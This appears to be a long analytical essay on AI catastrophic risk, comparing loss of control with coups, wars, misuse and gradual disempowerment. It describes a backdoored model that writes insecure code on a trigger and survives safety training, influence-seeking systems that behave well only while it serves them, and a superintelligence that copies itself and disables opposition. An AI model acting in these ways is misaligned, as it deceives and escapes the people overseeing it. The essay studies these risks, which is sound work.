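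Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't watch their populations closely enough to reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely: many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

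Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from some disasters of that size, so his vulnerable world hypothesis covers more than existential risk. He describes four ways the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | How devastation happens | His illustration | What might prevent it |
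|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Policing that stops every attempt, in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
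| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it because they think the benefits are greater | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, unless less careful people follow |

He names AI among the technologies that might one day create the incentives in type 2a.

Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help little. Nobody knows whether a future type 1 technology would let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. On that assumption, he estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

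A rough calculation shows why. Eight billion deaths is about 3.9 factors of ten more than a million. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 factors of ten, so it changes the outcome in at most 0.3/3.9, or about 8%, of cases. By the same reasoning, imperfect AI safeguards protect people from this type of danger much less than their success rate suggests, although Bostrom doesn't make the connection. Safeguards that stopped nine attackers in ten would cut the number of attackers by one factor of ten and change the outcome in at most about a quarter of cases.

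He concludes that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance offer general protection. The policing might require a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously sends video and sound for software to analyse. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't recommend building it, and he accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh that risk.

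### How a recipe for ruin differs

A recipe for ruin is narrower than Bostrom's black ball. Nielsen defines it as a simple, inexpensive recipe that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require the technology to be cheap or simple, because a weapon that only superpowers could afford would count if they had strong enough reasons to use it. Nielsen acknowledges that his version is more extreme. It also involves greater damage, at least in his 2025 essay, where he has in mind the end of humanity or the death of more than 90% of people.

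Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on circumstances. A disease that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. The order of invention matters too, since long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances.

In 2026 Nielsen proposed asking how vulnerable the world is, instead of whether it is vulnerable. He writes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't have ended humanity, and that by 1960 they plausibly could have, though keeping up the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly puts "world-changing destruction" within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

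### Whether such recipes exist

Nielsen acknowledges that nobody has found a recipe for ruin. His belief that someone will rests largely on intuition. He thinks such intuition comes from training, which gives physicists and chemists, but few economists, a feel for how much power is hidden in matter. He also points to past surprises such as the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, had assured President Truman that it would never go off.

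Nielsen gives three reasons why better evidence is hard to find. If people can describe a route to extinction today, discovering it didn't take a superintelligence. A convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who could describe a route in detail has good reason not to. For this last reason, in 2026 he cut a discussion of specific pathogens from the published version of his talk.

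These reasons explain why evidence would be scarce if recipes for ruin existed, but it would also be scarce if they didn't, so the reasons don't support "very likely". Bostrom's position seems more defensible. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That is enough to justify concern when so much is at stake, though it doesn't show whether this danger is larger than loss of control.

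The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence for both sides. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew of a bomb design so simple that he preferred to keep it to himself. At least two people later produced plausible designs of their own. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, and he thinks this may be because fissile material is still hard to get. Understanding spread much further than the ability to use it. A recipe for ruin would have to lack any such bottleneck, or a superintelligence would have to find a way around it.

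Bottlenecks might also slow discovery. Some facts about the world take a long time to observe, however intelligent the observer, so even a large number of brilliant AI scientists might speed up science less than one would expect. Nielsen agrees that some bottlenecks will remain and new ones will appear, but he still expects superintelligence to remove enough bottlenecks to make science much faster.

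### How long safeguards keep a capability contained

Nielsen gives two examples of how further training could weaken safeguards. He cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. In *Which Future?*, he also notes that researchers at the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, kept some hazardous data out of the training of a biological model called Evo 2, but warned in their paper that further training might undo this precaution.

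People could retrain these models because the developers had published their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can alter it, and the developer can't take that copy back. The time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a company's safeguards can keep a capability from other people.

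*Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, which it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

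On these figures, a closed company's safeguards delay the spread of a capability by months, which supports Nielsen's premise. But the index doesn't measure dangerous skills, and the lag varies by task. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights, which governments could forbid. And if AI began to speed up its own development, systems four months apart might differ greatly in power.

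Nielsen thinks safeguards fail because models spread, yet he somewhat reluctantly supports publishing the most advanced models, because outsiders can then test them more thoroughly. He also hopes, with low confidence, that publication will keep power from concentrating in a few companies. If recipes for ruin are as likely as he believes, it isn't clear that those benefits are worth the risk.

### What beginners could do with AI in a laboratory

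A capable model gives people power only if they can act on what it tells them. Researchers call the extra ability that an AI system gives its user "uplift". AI companies and governments have named biological risk as one of the most important emerging risks to study, but most public tests have involved planning and looking things up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in a real laboratory.

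The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They assigned 77 at random to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

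Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Almost every intermediate step that the researchers tracked was also reached by more people in the AI group. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

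So mid-2025 models didn't make beginners competent at this work. But the trial had only nine successes in total, so its main comparison could have missed a doubling of the success rate.

The result is some evidence for bottlenecks. People with AI struggled to identify the right materials, partly because the models often gave them wrong answers. A better model might fix that, but it would not necessarily fix a lack of manual skill. However, the trial tested beginners working alone, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists. It also tested models that advise people, while Nielsen worries about a superintelligence that could do the experiments itself.

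The models have also improved since then. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, which is about the same given the margins of error. People can now download and retrain a model that roughly matches the general capability of the strongest models available at the time of the trial.

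### Whether defences can keep up

Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that humanity will defend itself as it always has. Governments can control dangerous equipment, suppliers can screen what they sell, and police and intelligence agencies can look for people planning attacks. All of them will have AI to help.

He agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, and expects it to keep working for a while. States responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to nuclear weapons with a treaty against their spread. But new threats often require all of society to respond, and institutions change more slowly than technology. Bostrom similarly worries that people might learn of a vulnerability only days or hours before somebody exploits it, while an international agreement can take decades. During the Cold War, both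 superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, but still kept most of their weapons.

AI might make protection faster or cheaper. Nielsen mentions a proposal for wearable devices that detect threats in the environment and develop countermeasures in real time. He also repeats an observation, which he calls slightly tongue-in-cheek, that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property. A rich society could afford to make its buildings much safer if biological disasters became common enough.

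Defenders would also have far more money than any cult, and they could have better AI for as long as open models lag behind closed ones. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a defence against a pathogen has to protect people everywhere. Nielsen's pessimism depends on AI helping attackers past their bottlenecks more than it helps defenders past theirs. That is plausible for a weapon that a small group can make and release by itself, but less so for one that requires factories, scarce materials or long testing, which give defenders time and something to look for.

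Protection can also be politically dangerous. Surveillance has been important to the safety of aviation, nuclear materials and buildings, but Nielsen notes that it gives the people watching power over everyone else. He hopes for systems whose technical design prevents abuse, so that nobody has to trust the authorities, but admits that we don't yet know how to build them. A government able to stop every attack might also be able to stop every attempt to remove it, and a repressive world government that never fell would itself be an existential catastrophe.

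### Whether a rogue superintelligence is a special case

Nielsen describes a superintelligence as "a kind of recipe for ruin" and loss of control as "a special case" of his broader argument. But in a June 2025 postscript, he admitted that the first superintelligence would probably be extremely expensive, so it wouldn't be a recipe for ruin in his sense. He expects cheap ones to follow and thinks the point makes only a slight difference. The difference is larger if the first one takes over, because the harm would be done before a cheap one was built.

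An expensive rogue superintelligence fits Bostrom's hypothesis better. If its developers misjudged the danger, it would be a type 0 vulnerability. If they knew about the danger but feared a rival would build one first, it would be type 2a. Bostrom imagines a Manhattan Project whose leaders believe there is a 1% chance that a nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere. They may run the test anyway because Germany might run one.

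But Bostrom's categories also include pollution and accidents in physics laboratories, which have little in common with a rogue machine except that they could devastate civilisation. Placing a rogue superintelligence among them shows that it would be a very dangerous technology, which people worried about loss of control already believe, but not that some other danger explains this one. We could just as easily make loss of control explain the other dangers by defining it so broadly that an asteroid strike counts.

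The solutions differ as well. Bostrom thinks effective policing and global governance would protect the world against most vulnerabilities. They could help with a rogue superintelligence by allowing governments to ban or delay it. But a world government that decided to build a superintelligence would still need to know how to control it, and good government doesn't provide that knowledge.

Another objection from some readers of Nielsen's 2025 essay is that AI could disempower humanity without inventing anything. Suppose people gradually let AI systems run farms, power stations and transport, using robots much like the ones that exist today. If those systems acted together against people, they could cut off food and electricity. Nielsen could reply that the AI is itself the dangerous technology. But this technology would have spread through the whole economy at enormous expense, unlike a weapon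 that a small group can make cheaply.

The example does fit his general claim that AI is dangerous because of the power it confers, since the people in it have handed over a great deal of power. That claim is hard to deny, because a rogue system with no power would be harmless. His claim that the power will come from cheap, destructive inventions is much more specific, and could be false even if the general one is true. The general claim also doesn't make control a secondary matter. Every fire needs oxygen, but fire codes mostly cover wiring, materials and exits, because people can change those.

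The US armed forces have long had enough power to overthrow the government and have never done so. Anyone judging how dangerous they are would want to know whom they obey as well as what weapons they have. Nielsen himself mentions this case in a footnote about governing powerful AI and suggests it would be useful to understand why there has never been a coup.

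## Catastrophes that need no rogue machine

A general who wanted to overthrow the US government would need thousands of people to cooperate, including officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out, and officials to keep collecting taxes afterwards. AI systems that did those jobs could make their cooperation unnecessary. This is one of several ways in which AI might permanently ruin humanity's prospects without any machine pursuing goals of its own. Others involve wars between states whose AI systems obey them, or a slow, unplanned transfer of decisions to machines. People keep control of AI throughout some of these scenarios but lose it without resisting in others.

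### Coups without accomplices

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They start from the fact that every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation. The plotters who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose weapons and ministries ran on AI wouldn't face such refusals, provided the systems obeyed only that leader.

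A head of state could seize power openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the office, one department at a time. Each replacement might be lawful and even save money. An executive at an AI company could do it secretly, by training systems to serve the executive's interests and then selling them to the armed forces. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to take over.

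Some experimental evidence supports the secret version. In an Anthropic experiment of January 2024, researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and later safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. The researchers planted it on purpose, as a corrupt executive would, so the experiment is more informative about this kind of coup than about spontaneous scheming.

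The open version looks easier to stop because it would take years of purchases that legislatures, courts and rival officers could see. It also needs machines that can do the physical work of soldiers and police. Plotters may also struggle to keep the best systems to themselves, since open-weight models have been only a few months behind the best closed ones, though they would have longer if they never released their best system.

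If such a coup succeeded, the AI would be working as its operators wanted, and they could still direct, correct or switch it off. Everyone else would have lost control of their government, perhaps for good, but that is different from humans losing control of AI. But by removing the people who might refuse orders, the plotters would also remove many of the people who could check what the machines were doing. If the systems turned out to have other aims, few people would be left to stop them.

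### When alignment helps the wrong people

A coup of this kind requires AI that reliably follows instructions, which alignment research tries to produce. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take this to be a real trade-off. They consider future AI agents that outperform humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Such an agent might disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but if it does what its operators want, they might use it to do the same. Work that reduces the risk of misalignment may therefore increase the risk of misuse.

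They don't think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". A system aligned with a particular group puts everyone else at risk, but a system could instead be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally. However, the methods developers use don't restrict them to aligning systems with everyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer, whatever those preferences are. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and it can make a model less honest as easily as more honest. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback instead of people, acknowledged that their method could also make harmful systems easier to train.

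Companies use some of the same methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this doesn't cancel out the danger, because a model nobody had trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous in the first place. Users can also bypass refusals easily, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove them cheaply. The people in the best position to misuse a system are therefore its own developers, or a government that can coerce them.

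The conflict is clearest with corrigibility, a system's acceptance of correction from outside. Corrigibility protects against a rogue machine because people could change its goals if they turned out to be bad, but it also allows whoever gets hold of the system to give it worse ones. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in rules against helping with coups, so that an AI army might refuse an unlawful order as a human one sometimes does. The refusal would offer little protection if the president could have the army retrained the next morning, yet an army that nobody could retrain is close to what people worried about loss of control fear. One compromise would be to require several independent bodies to approve any change to the system, though this would protect against both dangers only as long as the bodies stayed independent.

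Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system keeps its operators' original goals even after they change their minds, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change along with theirs. Dynamic alignment prevents the system's goals from diverging from its operators', but it also makes the system more useful to operators with a long and complicated plan to seize power.

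Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and accept that their conclusion is speculative. They also don't estimate how large either effect is, which matters because one could far outweigh the other. If, to use invented figures, better alignment cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 5%, the work would still be well worth doing despite the trade-off.

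Some measures might reduce both risks, including research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on governance, such as slowing races between developers, having outsiders assess systems before release, and making companies liable for harm. They also expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover. Laws and institutions affect who gets access to AI and what those people can do with it, but by assumption they couldn't restrain a system already powerful enough to overthrow them.

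### Wars that nobody's machine started

People often sort the risks of technology into accidents, where something doesn't work as intended, and misuse, where somebody intends harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 article that this leaves out a third category, which they called structural risk. When people explain a harm as an accident or misuse, they tend to look at the last step before it, such as the system that failed or the person who abused the technology. A structural explanation describes how the technology changed the situation in which everybody was acting.

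One example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better AI could help a state find its rival's hidden missile launchers. The rival would then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to fire. War could become more likely even if the AI worked perfectly and states used it only for surveillance.

Competition can also lead states to give up human oversight. Two hostile states might each require an officer to approve any launch by their missile defences, which takes two minutes. If one state removes the officer, its defences respond in seconds and the other state is at a disadvantage. Each is better off removing its officer whatever the other does, so both do. A false alarm on one side can then set off a series of automated responses before either government has time to call the other. This could start a war that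 neither government wanted, even though the machines on both sides followed their instructions.

It is harder to say who is in control here than in a coup. At the start, each government controls its own systems but not the other's. Once events move too fast for people to follow, neither government can stop its systems in time. That is a passive loss of control, but it may last only an hour. The war could be an existential catastrophe because of its destruction, which could be just as great if generals approved every launch.

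A war between AI-equipped states, however terrible, would be an existential catastrophe only if its weapons or after-effects caused extinction or permanent collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt. An argument for permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild enough for a worthwhile future.

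Andrew Critch's 2021 essay on multipolar failure describes how competition might lead to disaster in peacetime. A multipolar world has many powerful actors, none of which dominates the rest. In his main story, companies automate their management. Those that automate most fully grow fastest, and they trade more and more with each other in ways their human staff find hard to follow. Gradually these companies, taken together, come to serve production rather than people. They use up resources that humans need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen. By the time everyone realises what is happening, the companies' facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's daily needs, for anyone to shut them down.

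Critch's main point is that no particular company or AI system has to be at fault. If one company held back, a competitor would take over its business, with the same result. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever agents carry out each step. So examining each system and correcting any that misbehaved might not change much.

But the companies' owners need oxygen too, so it is odd that systems acting on their wishes would suffocate them. Either the systems have stopped doing what the owners want, which is a failure of alignment after all, or each owner would like to stop but gains nothing by stopping alone. The same question comes up in the better-known accounts of gradual decline.

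### Losing influence by degrees

One half of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early account of a catastrophe in which machines never attack. Machine learning is good at pursuing what people can measure, which often differs from what they want. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives. In his account, as AI takes over more of the work of companies and governments, society becomes very good at meeting such targets. The gap between the targets and what people care about widens, until human reasoning can no longer compete with systems that manipulate it.

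The other half is closer to the standard scenario. In it, training also produces systems that seek influence and behave well while that serves them. Then a shock such as a war or natural disaster sets off failures in many automated systems at once, and people can't recover. This doesn't require a single superintelligence, but the systems do act against people, so the loss of control is active rather than passive, as it was in the first half.

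In Christiano's first scenario, the AI systems are at least partly the cause, because they pursue the wrong thing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence even if AI systems never coordinate to take power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. In the paper's view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. This dependence matters at least as much as deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

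In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind firms that didn't. Labour law and payroll taxes would add to the cost of human workers but not of AI. People who expected machines to take their jobs would also spend less on training, giving employers even more reason to use machines.

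States have similarly depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and on most citizens obeying the law voluntarily, because no government can force everyone all the time. This dependence was one reason states extended schooling and political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought. This is in effect the mechanism behind an AI-enabled coup, but it can operate without anyone plotting one.

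The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most content, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect many people to turn to AI for the patience and affection they can't easily get from each other.

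Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to notice and stop this because the three systems affect one another. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, for example. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend next time. Meanwhile, voters have less money, and AI increasingly shapes what they read. The same process therefore weakens each system that might have corrected the others.

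Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even grow richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses put those resources to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but they would also count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards what it values.

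*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks. Of the two, AI companies' capability assessments usually cover only sudden loss of control. That isn't surprising, because an assessment of one model can show whether it resists shutdown, but not whether a country will still be able to do without it in twenty years.

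### Whether good advice would be enough

One objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that AI could help people prevent it. If every company, ministry and household had an honest AI adviser that shared its user's aims, the advisers would foresee the problem and warn people while they still had the votes and money to act. This objection is hard to dismiss, because gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible even when AI systems do what their users want, and most users presumably don't want to lose all influence over the future.

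But some people couldn't do much about the warning. An AI adviser might truthfully tell the head of a shipping company that people will lose control of the economy if every company hands its decisions to AI, and that her company will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. Governments have similarly understood decades of warnings from climate scientists better than they have acted on them.

Advisers could do more than warn. They might draft an agreement between the shipping companies, work out how to compensate those that would lose from it, and check that everyone kept to it. That might be enough if the main obstacles to cooperation are missing information and the time it takes to negotiate, which AI could remove. But if some people gain from the handover, good advice won't change their interests, and they will have excellent advisers too. The objection is therefore strongest early on, while most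 people still have enough power to outvote or outspend the few who benefit.

Even if machines do all the work, somebody owns them and receives the profits. If the owners are a few thousand shareholders whose systems obey them, most people have lost their influence to other people and not to AI. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this possibility, but they think a great deal of power might pass to the AI systems themselves, because the work would be too fast, large and complicated for owners to supervise. Some systems might even effectively own themselves.

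That reply may be right, but it makes the argument less distinctive. An owner who can't supervise a well-aligned system can still benefit from it, much as a patient benefits from a surgeon whose work she can't check. The economy would end up pursuing aims that no human shares only if the systems had such aims, or if competition favoured companies that reinvest everything and pay their owners nothing. The first is a failure of alignment, and the second is possible, though investors usually object to it. If the machines are still obedient, the hardest step to explain is the one from losing influence to losing one's life, since feeding eight billion people would take only a small share of a vastly larger economy.

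Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of the claim that states look after people because they need them. Several governments that live mainly off oil have been repressive, which fits the claim. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed anyone. It does suggest that institutions set up in advance can survive a change in where the state's money comes from.

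### Slow damage and sudden collapse

A catastrophe can also be gradual without anyone handing control to AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, many smaller harms build up and interact, making society less and less able to recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but are significant in total.

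Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and states watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. None of this has ended civilisation, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

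Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment more than the shared word suggests. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that may work better than ever but serve something other than people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario the economy collapses. AI's role also differs, since most of the harm in her scenario comes from criminals, companies and governments using systems that do roughly what they are told, along with some systems that make mistakes. After the blackout, neither people nor AI systems control events. It would be a stretch to call this loss of control over AI, and aligning the systems with their users would not have stopped the users who caused it.

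The accumulative picture is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without humanity ending, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of Covid and its economic effects showed. But societies kept functioning during Covid and then largely recovered, so it shows how fast trouble can spread but is a poor example of damage that can't be undone. She describes irreversible collapse in her scenario as a possibility, and says that simulations would be needed to develop the hypothesis further. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

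*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both kinds of gradual scenario, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that both assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while humans decline. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, electricity and long supply chains. These would be hard to maintain amid blackouts and regional wars, so a collapse might disable much of the AI that had caused it. A slow handover wouldn't necessarily damage the supply chains, but mass unemployment might lead to strikes, elections and laws that slowed the handover down.

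Kasirzadeh's distinction has a practical consequence that doesn't depend on the details of the 2040 scenario. A single dangerous project calls for central control, such as international monitoring of the kind governments use against the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulating harms call for many regulators, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, much as financial supervisors look for risks that no single bank can see.

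### Four cases side by side

Four short invented cases make it easier to see which of these catastrophes involve loss of control.

In one scenario, a president replaces the army and the tax service with AI systems that obey only the president, then cancels the next election. In another, two rival states give obedient AI systems command of their missiles, and a border incident escalates into a war that kills most people in both countries. In a third, companies, ministries and families spend forty years leaving more and more decisions to AI because it decides better than they do, until nobody understands the economy well enough to take the decisions back. In a fourth, a company builds a superintelligence that copies itself to computers around the world and disables all opposition within a week.

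| Case | Who is in control? | Does technical alignment prevent it? | Can it be reversed? | Is it loss of control over AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient system in a dictator's hands | The dictator | No, if the system serves the dictator. Perhaps, if it refuses unlawful orders and the dictator can't retrain it | Perhaps, but with fewer chances than in past dictatorships | No, as long as somebody can command the system |
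| Many obedient systems at war | Each government controls its own systems at first. Nobody controls the war | No, though more reliable systems would cause fewer false alarms | Yes, if enough people and institutions survive | Not at first. Passive if events outrun the commanders |
| Slow handover that nobody chose | People in name, and in the end nobody | Only in part. It ensures honest advice but not agreement between competitors | Yes at an early stage, perhaps not later | Yes, passive |
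| Sudden takeover | The superintelligence | Yes, if it works | Almost certainly not | Yes, active |

Sienicki and Sienicki count delegation to AI as permanent disempowerment only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that lets AI run its railways hasn't reached that point if it can overrule the system, replace it, or change the law that put it in charge. So the slow handover becomes an existential catastrophe only when nobody could take the decisions back even if everyone wanted to. That happens some time after AI begins making most of the decisions, and people might not notice when it does.

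Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, allies defected, the public revolted or a foreign army invaded. Obedient machines would make defections and revolts much less effective. The ruler would still die, but the death might be less likely to end the dictatorship. If the machines follow whoever holds the office, a successor inherits the same power. If instead the ruler has ordered them to enforce the present laws forever and accept no new instructions, nobody can direct, correct or stop them after the ruler dies. The dictatorship has then become a loss of control, even though the machines have never disobeyed an order.

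Only the sudden takeover needs a rogue machine. The slow handover could lead to a similar end without one, which counts against treating the rogue machine as the central danger. It doesn't clearly count against treating control as central, because by the last stage people can't direct, correct or stop the systems that run their world, and that fits the definition of loss of control. Someone who thinks the main problem is keeping control of AI can reasonably claim this case as a second example. Bengio and colleagues would classify it elsewhere, because they confine their chapter on loss of control to the active form. People could therefore agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether control was the problem.

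Sudden takeover and slow handover are different problems, although counting both as loss of control makes it look like a larger share of the danger. To prevent a sudden takeover, researchers have to find out what goals a system has and be able to change them. To prevent a slow handover, societies would have to limit what they delegate, find ways for people to keep income and influence without work, and get competitors to accept the same limits. Someone could solve either problem and make almost no progress on the other, so a foundation that spent all its money on loss of control would still have to choose between them.

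The coup and the war are harder to count as cases of loss of control. In both, people do the damage with machines that obey them, and any loss of control comes afterwards, when a ruler dies or commanders can't keep up. Someone who thinks the other dangers grow out of loss of control would have to explain why, in these two cases, loss of control grows out of the danger instead.

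## How estimates divide the risk among the paths

Whether loss of control is central in the most literal sense depends on its share of the total risk. Many people have published estimates of the total, but far fewer have divided it between loss of control and everything else. Two of the more detailed attempts are a 2020 survey and a 2023 contest essay.

### What safety researchers thought in 2020

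*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers who worked at leading AI safety and governance organisations or independently. Seventy-five (56%) replied. They assumed that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was to have happened in each of five ways, or in some other way. The last column below was not part of the questionnaire.

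| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control over AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes, active |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Yes, active |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence | Yes, passive |
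| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI | No |
| Misuse | Somebody causes the catastrophe on purpose with AI, other than in such a war | No |

The second and third scenarios come from the two halves of Christiano's 2019 essay. Respondents gave similar estimates for all five named scenarios, with medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. Their estimates for "other scenarios" were highest, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%.

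Whether loss of control has most of the probability depends on how many scenarios we count as loss of control. Respondents gave the standard scenario, a single hostile superintelligence, about a sixth of the probability on average. Adding influence-seeking systems brings the share to about a third. All three scenarios with misaligned AI together received about half, and the median respondent's own total for the three was exactly 50%. The true share for all three may be somewhat higher, because some of the "other" scenarios that respondents described were variations on them.

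Although the averages were similar, most researchers did not think the dangers were about equally likely. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. The middle half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

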